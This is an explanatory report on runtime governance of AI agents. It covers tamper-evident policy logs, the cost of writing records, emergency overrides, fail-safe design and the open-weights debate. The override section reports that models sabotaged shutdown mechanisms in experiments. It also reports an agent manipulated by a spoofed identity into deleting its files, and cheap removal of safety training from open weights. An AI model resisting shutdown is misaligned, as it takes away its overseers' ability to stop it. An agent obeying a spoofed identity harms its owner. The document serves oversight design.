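| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 20418, 12 May, 09:14:02: pay €6,000 to Harbour Print, account ending 3307 |
| User | M. Okafor, accounts clerk, signed in with a security key |
| Agent | Payments agent, instance 12 |
| Model version | April release, instructions version 31 |
| Policy identifier and hash | PAY-04, version 7; hash beginning 8c1f |
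| Rule matched | Rule 3: a manager must approve payments above €5,000 |
| Decision | Ask a person |
| Reason | Amount is above the limit; supplier is on the approved list |
| Approver | L. Brandt, finance manager, approved this amount and account at 09:31:40 |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment at 09:31:44 |

The approval came 17 minutes after the decision, so a real system would probably store the last two fields as separate entries with the same request number. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* does not allow anyone to edit a finished record. A correction is a new record that refers to the old one.

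Logging the policy's hash with its version number reveals whether someone has changed the limit to €10,000 and still calls the policy version 7. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI that computes the hash from the same text the checker runs, so a careless programmer can't attach one policy's label to another policy's decisions. *Five Primitives* recommends versioning the definitions of actions too. If "refund" covered only cash in May but also included store credit from June, a May record is hard to interpret without the May definition.

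Applying the spending limit doesn't require the model version, but the version helps explain changes in what the agent proposes. If the agent starts proposing twice as many payments above the limit the day after an update, the update is a likely cause.

The approver field is easy to get wrong. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with made-up records from a firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, a separate permissions server logged the user's approval of that recipient and that exact file, and the mail gateway logged a matching delivery four seconds later. For another, the agent's own chat window logged that the user had clicked to confirm, but the permissions server held no approval. The second email broke the policy. The user may have meant to approve it, but only the agent's side recorded the click,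 and nothing tied it to an approval of that file for that recipient.

Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program that checks requests against written rules, already covers part of this record. The sample entry in its *Decision Logs* contains a decision number, the revision of the policy, the input (a request to read a page at "/salary/bob"), the result (allowed), the requester's network address and the time. The sample has no field for an approver or for what happened next, so a company would need to record those elsewhere and link them by the decision number.

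### Making changes to the log detectable

A policy log is most useful in a dispute, which is also when someone may want to alter it. Tamper-evident logging makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking records by their hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on proving when a document existed.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. If *H* is the hash function, the hash of record *n* is

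*hₙ* = *H*(record *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

If someone changes record 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 401. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every record from 401 on. A computer can do that very quickly, so the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash, called the head, to an outsider, whose copy the culprit can't change.

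The *Five-Plane* paper tested a bare chain and a chain with a certified head by deleting one random record from a log, 2,000 times. The bare chain exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and the chain with a certified head exposed all of them. The bare chain missed a deletion when the deleted record was the last one, because no later record referred to it. Its miss rate of 11.8% implies that the logs were very short, with around eight or nine records each. In a log of 100,000 records, a random deletion would almost never hit the last record, but someone covering up a recent mistake would remove that record deliberately.

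A digital signature links a record to the signer's secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Brömme (2026) notes in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a valid signature shows which key signed the record, but the signer may have been dishonest or had no authority to approve anything. Similarly, a hash that an outsider received on Tuesday shows that the record existed by Tuesday, but its contents may still be false.

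Hash chains are inconvenient for proving that a log contains a particular record. If a customer has only the head of the chain and wants proof that record 40,000 is in a log of 100,000, the company has to supply material for each of the 60,000 later records so that the customer can recompute the chain. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The system hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left.

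In a log of eight records, the proof that record 3 is included takes three hashes. The customer hashes record 3 and combines it with the hash of record 4, then with the joint hash of records 1 and 2, then with the joint hash of records 5 to 8. If the result equals the published root, record 3 was in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so the number needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up. For 100,000 records, log₂(100,000) is about 16.6, so the proof takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at 32 bytes each. The customer doesn't need to see anyone else's records.

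Merkle trees work at very large scale. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Anyone can check these logs and notice when an issuer has given a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the current rules.

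A company can also issue signed receipts. RuntimeGuard-AI, for example, returns one with each decision, containing the request's number and the record's position in the log. If the company later claims to have no record of the decision, whoever holds the receipt can challenge it to produce the matching entry. None of these methods shows that a log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines several of them, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it cannot protect an event that never reached the recorder.

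### The cost of writing each record

A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before saving it to disk, and loses that data if the power fails first. If a checker approves a payment before its record reaches the disk, the payment may end up with no record. Waiting for the disk prevents this but slows every payment down. Beshane built a prototype to measure this trade-off. The published code for an earlier version did not reproduce its claimed performance, so Beshane discarded much of the design and rebuilt a smaller system.

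The new test ran on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip. Beshane compared four ways of handling a decision, with one, four or eight workers sending requests at once and with three prompt sizes. Each combination ran 20 times in random order, for 720 runs. Each run measured 1,000 requests after 200 warm-up requests. These are the results for four workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, roughly a page of text. A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, and a millisecond (ms) is a thousandth.

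| What happens before the system replies | Median time | Slowest 1% take at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.94 µs | 3.1 µs | 1.7 million |
| Check, plus a signed record in memory | 142 µs | 238 µs | 27,193 |
| Check, plus a signed record on disk | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| The same, with the file's metadata also on disk | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Checking the policy takes almost no time. Signing a record and buffering it in memory makes each request about 150 times slower, and waiting for the disk makes it another 113 times slower. Part of this delay is time spent in a queue, because the system writes records one at a time to keep them all in one order, and each write takes about 4 milliseconds. The delay is about 16 milliseconds with four workers and 32 with eight, but the total stays near 240 requests a second however many workers there are.

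Making the log tamper-evident takes little time by comparison. Building and signing a Merkle tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, or about one microsecond per record, and checking that a record belonged to the tree took 4 microseconds. After a restart, the system reloaded and checked 100,000 records in just under a second.

A designer has to choose between speed and records that survive a crash. A busy system that buffers records in memory could lose thousands of them in a crash, including some for actions that have already taken effect. RuntimeGuard-AI at least makes the choice visible, because each receipt shows whether the record had reached the disk. If a write to the log fails, the system stops accepting requests to avoid leaving a gap.

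The delay is probably acceptable for most agents. The *Five-Plane* paper estimates that one agent action takes between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, mostly because the model and its tools are slow, so another 16 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable. Throughput matters more. At 240 requests a second, one machine could record the refund agent's 60,000 monthly decisions in about four minutes. A chatbot that receives 5,000 requests a second would need about 21 such logs in parallel, and would lose the single order of events. It could instead write records to disk in batches, as many databases do, but this would add a short wait for each batch to fill. Beshane did not test batching.

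A company could also set the requirement by type of action. The payments agent would wait until the record is written to disk before making any payment, because money is hard to recover, but would use buffered records when it only looks up an invoice. This seems a better default than one setting for all actions.

The measurements are for a single pattern-matching rule and one disk. A check that calls a safety classifier would take far longer than a microsecond, and another disk might be faster or slower. The test also left out network delays, and it kept only one copy of the log, so a record already written to disk would be lost if that disk failed.

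### Audit evidence and ordinary logs

The *Five-Plane* paper argues that ordinary software logs aren't enough because they are written for programmers rather than auditors. Programmers add log messages to help themselves find bugs, in whatever form suits them and wherever they think of it. An auditor may read the record years later, without access to the original system or anyone who worked on it. Audit evidence therefore needs a fixed format, one record for every decision, and a way to detect changes. It should also make sense when some records are missing.

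The paper's architecture is meant to provide this by making each decision in one place. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead. Four other planes then carry out the decision using controls a company already has: the network, the identity system that issues permissions, the machine the agent runs on, and the data stores. Each plane reports whether it did its part, and the system combines the reports into one record. In the more common arrangement, a firewall, an identity system and a data filter would each decide separately and keep separate logs, so no single log would show the whole action.

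The paper gives the example of an agent summarising a quarterly report. The system approves the plan and limits the search to finance documents that the user may read. When the agent selects its reading tool, the system removes the agent's permission to write to external locations for the rest of the session. It also replaces personal details in the report with placeholders before the agent receives it. The agent then reads the report without incident. An ordinary log might record only that the agent opened a file. The audit record includes the removed permission, the placeholders, the clauses that required them, and confirmation from the other planes that they complied.

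Another draft submitted to the IETF similarly notes that existing audit tools often capture isolated events without linking them to what the user wanted or who delegated the task. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, disputes are often about those links.

Zhao gives the example of an email whose permissions log has been lost. An auditor who finds no approval might conclude that none was given, but the lost log may have contained one. Zhao would call this case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault. The *Five-Plane* paper similarly calls for distinguishing a missing record from an action that never happened. In 1,000 simulated workflows with some records removed, its method never ruled out an action that had taken place. The simulation used no real agents or company systems, so it shows that the method is consistent but not that it would work in a real company.

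It may be hard to find an agent on which to try the full design, which intervenes at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the final record. According to the paper, few agent products let outside software see the plan. Almost all allow a check just before a tool runs, which is enough for a useful policy log but misses the agent's earlier choices.

A single record can serve several readers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing users the important steps, developers the full sequence including errors, and auditors the policy and model versions and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the stated reasons for it, the company responsible and how to seek a remedy.

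### Adding approvals and waivers

The invoice record shows that version 7 of the payments policy applied, but not who approved that version or why. Ojewale and colleagues want an audit trail that combines technical events, such as training a model or changing its instructions, with three kinds of human decision. An approval lets something go ahead. A waiver suspends a normal requirement for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the company has the right to use its training data. Each entry names the person responsible and records their reasons, the scope of the decision and any supporting documents.

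They illustrate the need with an imaginary bank whose AI assistant answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later judge the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. The bank has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, which customers had access to it through feature flags, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. With the audit trail, investigators can filter for that assistant's events around the date of the complaint. They would still have to interview staff and work out why the assistant gave that advice.

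Their other example is a health system whose assistant drafts notes after patients' visits. Several months after launch, the safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. A log of individual drafts could show what the assistant wrote. The wider trail could also show when someone changed the template for follow-up plans, and which risk assessment the managers relied on when they extended the assistant beyond its first group of doctors. In a staged release, that extension is a gate, so outsiders can also use the trail to check whether the organisation respected its own gates.

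Ojewale and colleagues propose a small set of common fields that different industries could extend. A set for high-risk systems might require a logged approval before any deployment. Software could then find every deployment without one, much faster than searching through emails. They also built a working example in Python that writes training events, requests to the model and human approvals to the same hash-chained file. It shows that the approach is technically easy, though persuading busy managers to record honest reasons for waivers is likely to be harder.

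They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not what caused them. If complaints rose the week after a new template was introduced, the cause may be the template or a staff shortage at the hospital. They leave to future research the questions of how auditors would use such a trail and whether having one changes people's behaviour. A manager who knows that a waiver will carry their name may think harder before granting it, or may avoid the record by granting waivers over the phone.

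## The case for keeping an emergency override

A policy log can show that an agent broke a rule, or that the rule was wrong, but only after the agent has acted. Gates and live checks are meant to stop such actions beforehand, but they will eventually miss some, because rare faults can pass every gate and a rule covers only what its author thought of. Supporters of emergency overrides conclude that someone must be able to stop or reverse a running system even before anyone understands the fault.

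The robot simulation by Qin and colleagues illustrates how harmful actions get through. Checks before tasks began stopped nearly all unauthorised actions, but once tasks were under way, the monitor caught only 61.3% of violations and only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot. These figures are not estimates for real robots, because the researchers chose the monitor's sensitivity and had it ignore nearby people except in settings meant to be shared with people. They kept the sensitivity low in some settings because a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms, a trade-off that real operators face too.

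### Stopping first and diagnosing later

Engineers who run large websites reached the same conclusion about ordinary software. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage. A generic mitigation helps with many kinds of breakage, so engineers can use it before they fully understand the problem. The most common is a rollback, which returns the service to an earlier version. The engineer on call can roll back if they suspect the latest version, without first working out which of its many changes is to blame.

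Suppose a fault starts affecting customers at 2:00, and engineers find the cause at 3:30 and install a repair at 4:00. Rolling the service back at 2:10 would reduce the disruption from two hours to ten minutes, and the diagnosis could wait until morning. Mace therefore judges a team by its time to mitigate rather than its time to fix. Diagnosis is hard to speed up, because a team that could easily find its faults would probably not have released them.

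The case for an emergency override is probably stronger for AI agents than for conventional software. A programmer can often trace a crash to a line of code, but an agent's mistake may come from the model, its instructions, a tool, a document it read or an email from an attacker. Repeating the request may not reproduce the mistake.

An operator who stops first still needs some idea of the type of fault. Mace gives the example of engineers who move traffic away from a server with a bad release, then see the same errors half an hour later when the next server gets that release. A mitigation can also do more damage than the original fault. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe how Google's engineers tried a risky way of shedding load during a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 and set off a chain of further failures. They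 advise matching the risk of a mitigation to the severity of the outage. To do that, an operator needs several overrides to choose from.

### Overrides from one action to the whole system

Overrides differ mainly in how much they stop. Here is how six of them would affect a shop's customer-service agent.

| Override | What happens | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one action | A supervisor refuses a $900 refund | The rest of the agent's work |
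| Pause one agent | One copy stops and keeps its place in the task | All other copies |
| Revoke one tool | No copy can issue refunds | Answering questions and looking up orders |
| Return to an older version | Last week's model, instructions or policy replaces today's | The full service, without recent changes |
| Fall back to a weaker model or a person | A simpler model answers questions and staff decide refunds | A slower or more limited service |
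| Shut everything down | Customers get no response from the system | Nothing automated |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a move away from having only two options, allowing an agent to run or killing it. It cites IBM's AGENTSAFE, a framework with a "containment ladder" whose lower rungs limit how often the agent can call its tools and isolate sensitive resources. The top rung is a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. *MI9* (2025), another proposed framework, uses emergency termination only when milder steps have failed. That is reasonable when harm develops slowly, but an operator who sees an agent deleting patient records should terminate it immediately.

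Revoking a tool can confuse an agent, which may keep trying to use it. *MI9* recommends telling the agent what has changed and, where possible, leaving it a read-only version of the tool. Revocation may also achieve little if the agent has delegated work to sub-agents that still have access. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Operators also need to locate delegated work to stop it, so *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates.

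Returning to an older version does not undo what the newer one did. The shop can restore last week's refund policy in seconds, but the refunds already paid stay in customers' accounts. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, whose framework the *Singapore Consensus* also cites, therefore want both stop and "undo" mechanisms to be mandatory. Undoing an action is often harder than stopping it. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some of the robot's abilities, such as inspecting an area, had no earlier state to restore.

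### Five modes of human authority

Qin and colleagues also set out five modes in which a person can have authority over a robot, such as one that carries medicines between hospital wards.

With approval required, a nurse confirms each trip before the robot sets off. With approval on escalation, the robot needs approval only for high-risk trips, such as opioid deliveries. In interrupt mode, it needs no approval, but a nurse can pause or stop it at any time. In takeover mode, a person can steer it directly. With review only, staff review the robot's actions afterwards.

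The modes differ most when nobody is paying attention. If the nurse is at lunch, a robot that needs approval waits, while a robot that the nurse may interrupt carries on. Approval is safer by default but slower, and it becomes impractical if the robot makes hundreds of trips a day. Takeover also requires someone who can drive the robot, and a way to transfer control without the robot dropping its load. Review cannot stop an action, so it suits only actions that staff can correct later.

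An operator can combine the modes and vary them by place. The same robot might move freely in an empty basement but need approval in a crowded corridor. Whatever the mode, the interface should show the person the proposed action, the risk and the reason for the request, and log their response.

In the simulation, the system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the override interface, it let all of them through. A random number generator answered the requests in place of a person, so the test shows that the robot waits for an answer but not how good people's answers would be.

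### A control path outside the agent

An override should not depend on the system it is meant to stop, because that system may resist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction to the system prompt, which normally outranks a user's instructions, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a different test built from realistic, harmless ones, but that is still too high for an emergency override to rely on the system's cooperation.

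An emergency override works because a model only writes requests, which an ordinary program carries out. Perez points out that operators can stop that program, whatever the model writes, by revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting the connection. For a refund agent, the best place for the override is therefore the payment service, which can refuse the agent's requests.

Ordinary breakdowns are another reason to give the override a separate path. In February 2017, a fault at Google logged millions of people out of their devices and accounts. Walcer and colleagues recall that the engineers had expected to coordinate their response over Google's chat and video services, which depended on the same logins. A stop button on an agent's dashboard has the same weakness if the dashboard goes down with the agent.

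The control path also needs protection from attackers, so remote stop commands need authentication. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's.

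Authentication can also block someone who needs to use the override. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. An oven should have a physical switch that anyone can use, because turning it off is almost always safe. Stricter access makes sense for systems that could cause serious harm if stopped needlessly.

### Named authority and automatic triggers

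Someone must have the authority to use the emergency override and must know that they have it. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases such as deepfakes and fraud, where a stop was possible, usually nobody had clear authority to order it. When the AI acted physically or autonomously, the technical means to stop it were usually missing.

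After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The rule gives defined roles to both the person who notices a danger and the person who decides what to do about it. Similarly, a company with an AI agent that issues refunds could let any clerk raise an alarm and let the duty manager stop the agent without calling a director first.

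ISACA notes that companies often leave it unclear whether live controls are the responsibility of the security team, the engineers who run the platform or those who build each application. It recommends that security staff set the thresholds, platform staff run the shared controls and application staff connect their agents to those controls. If the deployer rents its agent, the contract can specify who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* advises agreeing on notice periods and remedies before anything goes wrong.

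People are also too slow to prevent some harms. An agent can sell a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, so *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving automated overseers some power to stop agents. Software can also detect when an agent gradually drifts from its task. Perez cites a monitor that flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. But a warning is useful only if something acts on it. According to ISACA, many companies can already score risk or detect anomalies, but the work continues because these tools aren't connected to anything that could interrupt it.

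Automatic controls should probably have less freedom to loosen limits than to tighten them. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a system in which automatic controls may lower a limit or stop the agent, but only a person may raise a limit. Otherwise, an attacker could feed the system reassuring data until it raised the limits. False alarms accumulate, however, and each leaves the agent more restricted until someone intervenes.

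Marín and Chaudhary's system also forecasts trouble by combining several safety margins into an index and dividing its current value by its rate of decline. An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second will reach zero in about 35 seconds. But a combined index can hide a single failing margin. In their worked example, an agent that screens loan applications refuses one group more and more often. After 300 applications, the index forecasts trouble at about application 1,519, but the gap in refusal rates is growing by 0.00052 per application and would pass its limit of 0.25 at about application 481. The system also checks each margin separately, and any operator who uses an average as a trigger should do the same. Marín and Chaudhary have not yet tested the system on live agents.

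### A safe state to fall back to

Stopping a system can itself do damage. A chemical plant holds hot material under pressure, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a planned order. Escalators similarly use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually so that riders don't fall.

Stopping an agent can also leave work unfinished. If a travel-booking agent stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one, the customer has no flight. Perez notes that a halted agent also leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has already sent. To reach a safe state, the travel-booking agent would have to finish or reverse the current booking, cancel scheduled tasks, and give staff a list of open cases. If an agent runs an essential service, such as a water supply, a safe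 state also requires another way to provide that service.

### Failing closed and failing open

The controls can break as well. If the policy checker crashes, the system must either block actions it cannot check (failing closed) or let them through (failing open). Qin and colleagues make failing closed the default, but concede that this may itself cause failures when time is critical. ISACA warns that a control becomes a new point of failure if nobody has decided how it should behave when part of it is unavailable.

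The choice depends on the relative costs. Let *c* be the cost of delaying one action, *p* the chance that an unchecked action is harmful, and *h* the cost of that harm. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

*c* < *p* × *h*

Failing closed, which means holding refunds while the checker is down, seems the better default for payments because the error rate may be far higher during an outage than on a normal day. The checker may have crashed because someone attacked it, or because of a fault that also affects the agent. Suppose a delayed refund costs the company $1 in goodwill and a wrong one costs $50. If one unchecked refund in a thousand is wrong, letting refunds through has an expected cost of 5 cents each, which is less than the cost of a delay. If half the refunds during an outage are wrong, the expected cost rises to $25 each, and holding them costs less.

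An AI system that warns nurses when a patient's oxygen is falling, however, should keep sending warnings even if the checker is down. Missing a warning may kill the patient, while a false one wastes a minute.

Chemical plants are commonly designed so that losing power or the signal from the shutdown system moves the process towards its safe state. An operator could do the same with an AI agent by giving it permission to act that expires every minute unless the control service renews it. An attacker who cut the connection to that service would then stop the agent rather than leave it running without a way to stop it.

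### Exceptions, restarts and drills

In an emergency, people sometimes need to loosen a rule. A hospital might let its agent read restricted records for an afternoon because the usual system is down. Security engineers call this "break-glass" access, after fire alarms. Marín and Chaudhary argue against ever allowing it while a system is running, because an attacker who gets hold of the exception can disable the defences while they still appear to be on.

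A complete ban on exceptions would be too strict for a hospital. A time limit is a reasonable compromise because it restricts how long a forgotten or stolen exception can do harm. If an exception ends after four hours, someone has to decide to renew it, and the policy log will record who did. But stops should not expire, or an agent that someone halted on Friday evening could restart at midnight just because a timer ran out.

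Restarting needs its own conditions. Perez finds that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect them. After a false alarm, the agent may be able to continue from where it paused, provided it first checks whether prices, balances or approvals have changed. After a real fault, someone should have to show that the fault is gone. Writing these conditions down in advance helps, because the pressure to restart will be strong during an outage.

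Finally, staff have to practise using the override. According to Mace, far too many teams believe they can roll back safely and learn otherwise during an outage. Drills also reveal side effects that are hard to predict from the design. For example, a company could stop its refund agent during a quiet period, measure the time from the stop order to the last payment, and check whether any scheduled task ran afterwards.

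### Twelve minutes of wrong refunds

A large online shop might receive 300 requests a minute for refunds on late parcels. An AI agent decides 10% of them, or 30 a minute, and staff decide the rest. The policy is to pay $50 if a parcel is more than three days late, and the agent normally pays about five refunds a minute. At 2 p.m. someone installs version 12 of the policy, which has "hours" where version 11 had "days". The agent applies the new policy as written and starts paying 20 wrong refunds a minute.

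The policy checker doesn't help, because every payment complies with the policy. The loss depends on the agent's share of the traffic, the number of wrong refunds there would be at full traffic, the size of each refund, and the time until someone or something stops it:

0.10 × 200 a minute × $50 × 12 minutes = $12,000

| | Agent handles 10% of requests | Agent handles all requests |
|---|---|---|
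| A person stops it at minute 12 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| An automatic trigger stops it at minute 2 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Staged release reduces the loss tenfold and the automatic trigger reduces it sixfold. Together they reduce it sixtyfold, from $120,000 to $2,000.

A simple trigger could revoke the agent's refund tool if the agent pays more than 15 refunds a minute for two minutes in a row. If normal refunds arrive independently at an average of five a minute, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of more than 15 in a given minute as about 0.00007. A one-minute rule would raise a false alarm about every ten days, and the two-minute rule about once in 400 years. Waiting for the second minute costs $1,000 in this incident, which seems worth it. Real refunds are not independent, though. A courier strike could produce hundreds of valid claims at once and set off the trigger.

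The trigger also misses subtle faults. If version 12 had caused only two wrong refunds a minute, the total would have stayed near seven and the trigger would not have fired. At $100 a minute, that fault would cost $144,000 in a day, more than the obvious fault at full traffic. Staff would have to recheck a random sample of decisions to catch it.

Engineers can revoke the refund tool without knowing about the hours and days. The agent can still answer questions, and its refund requests go to staff, who were already handling 270 a minute and now have 11% more work. If the agent were handling all the traffic, the shop might have no refund staff left to take over. If engineers also need to shut the agent down, they should first make sure its latest log records are on disk, because those are the ones they will need.

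The shop can then use the policy log to find out who was affected. Suppose a person stopped the agent at minute 12. The shop searches the log for decisions made under version 12 and finds 360, of which 300 were payments. It reruns all 360 requests under version 11 and gets a different answer for 240, which are the wrong refunds. The bank's records would list 300 payments of $50 but not which were wrong. If version 12 had also refused valid claims, the bank would have no record of those customers, but the rerun would find them. The shop can cancel any wrong refunds it has not yet sent to the bank, and decide whether recovering the others is worth annoying customers who did nothing wrong.

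The agent goes back to shadow running. Before it pays anyone again, version 13 of the policy has to produce the correct result on all 360 logged requests and on a sample of requests from normal days. The duty manager has to approve the restart, and the holding period begins again.

The shop should also release new policies in stages, as it did with the agent. It applied the new policy, version 12, to all of the agent's traffic at once. Walcer and colleagues recommend a canary release for every change. Their recommendation follows a 13-minute YouTube outage caused by an untested change to a setting, which engineers had been fairly sure was harmless. If version 12 had started with 1% of the shop's requests, the same 12 minutes would have cost $1,200.

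## The case for open release and against central control

The online shop could stop its refund agent, search the log and restart the agent as it chose because it was running the agent itself. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot monitor that copy or switch it off. Supporters of open release know this and still want capable models published. They think it is dangerous in itself for a few companies to control everyone's access, and that critics blame open models for harms that people could already cause without them.

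"Open" has several meanings in AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. Most of the dispute over open release is about these models.

### What outsiders gain

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its inner workings and keep studying the same version for years. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, and after that nobody can repeat earlier experiments. Safety filters can also interfere with research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. However, to trace a bias to its origin or find out whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, researchers need information about the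 training data as well as the weights.

In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers and practitioners for the Columbia Convening, a meeting on what openness should mean in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), an account of the meeting, lists reasons for openness that include finding security flaws through wide scrutiny, avoiding dependence on one supplier, and letting regulators assess large systems for themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a second convening on openness and safety, has authors from organisations as different as Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the AI Now Institute.

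One argument for open release is that it makes users less dependent on the developer, who alone decides what a closed model may do for users in every country and profession. The biologists whose questions Anthropic diverted to a weaker model could only complain and wait. With open weights, a laboratory could have changed the restriction itself. It could also have kept unpublished data on its own machines, an option that matters even more to hospitals and banks.

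A central override can also take a service away from people who have done nothing wrong. When Claude Fable 5 was suspended under the US export order, its users had to wait, whereas a company running downloaded weights would have carried on. Kapoor and colleagues worry more generally about many products depending on one model. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that endangered many computers because so many used processors from the same makers.

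Publishing weights gives people less independence than it may seem to. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour). Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost but still needs chips, which very few companies make. In a United Nations University report, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues warn that an openly licensed system may remain out of reach for people who lack the data, computers and expertise to run it. A clinic in a poor country may find a cheap hosted model more accessible than a free one it can't run.

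### Measuring risk against what already exists

Supporters of open release often object that a frightening demonstration proves little. If a model explains how to pick a lock but the public library has the same instructions, the model has hardly helped burglars. They argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology or closed models.

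Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the risk that open models add. For fraudulent emails, an analyst would first specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The second step is to establish how much of this fraud happens without open models, and the third is to examine existing defences, such as spam filters, which may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. The analyst looks for evidence of added risk only in the fourth step. The fifth is to assess how easily defenders could adapt, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

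Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open models increase the risk. They also cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those two studies tested much weaker models than today's, so their results may no longer hold.

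The method does not always support open release. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They rated it as considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Such images once took some skill with Photoshop. With an open image model, someone can fine-tune a version, using a short extra round of training, to depict a particular person, and then anyone can use that version. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop their spread. They recommended acting against the tailored versions and the sites that distribute the images.

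The added risk attributed to an open release depends on the baseline. A comparison with a hosted model should account for how well the hosted model's safeguards work, since people get past those too. But if the baseline includes every open model already published, a series of small increases in risk can look harmless. Five releases that each raise the risk by 10% over the one before raise it by 61% in total (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). An analyst should therefore also compare each release with a fixed starting point.

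Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers already identified. The second limit is serious because open release can't be undone, whereas a developer who discovers a new danger in a hosted model can still restrict it.

### How the three controls change

When Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days into its hosted stage, Stability AI lost control over whether and when to release them. According to Solaiman, the company had planned to publish the weights after that stage anyway, so the leak mainly changed the timing. But if testers had found a serious fault on day 13, Stability AI could have corrected only the hosted version.

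How much control anyone has over a model depends on who runs it.

| Control | Developer runs the model | Hosting company runs public weights | User runs public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developer can widen or narrow access | Host can limit its own customers, who can go elsewhere | No outside limit |
| Policy log | Developer can record every request | Host can keep a log; developer sees it only by agreement | Exists only if the user keeps one |
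| Emergency override | Developer can stop all use | Host can stop its own service | Only the user can stop that copy |

Publishing a model's weights also makes its pre-release tests less reliable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which argues for restricted access, cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Another group did something similar with about a hundred training examples. A model can therefore pass its safety evaluation even though modified versions of it would fail, and nobody has to test those versions before using them. Researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, but in that case the developer can detect the attack and revoke access.

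### Substitutes and their limits

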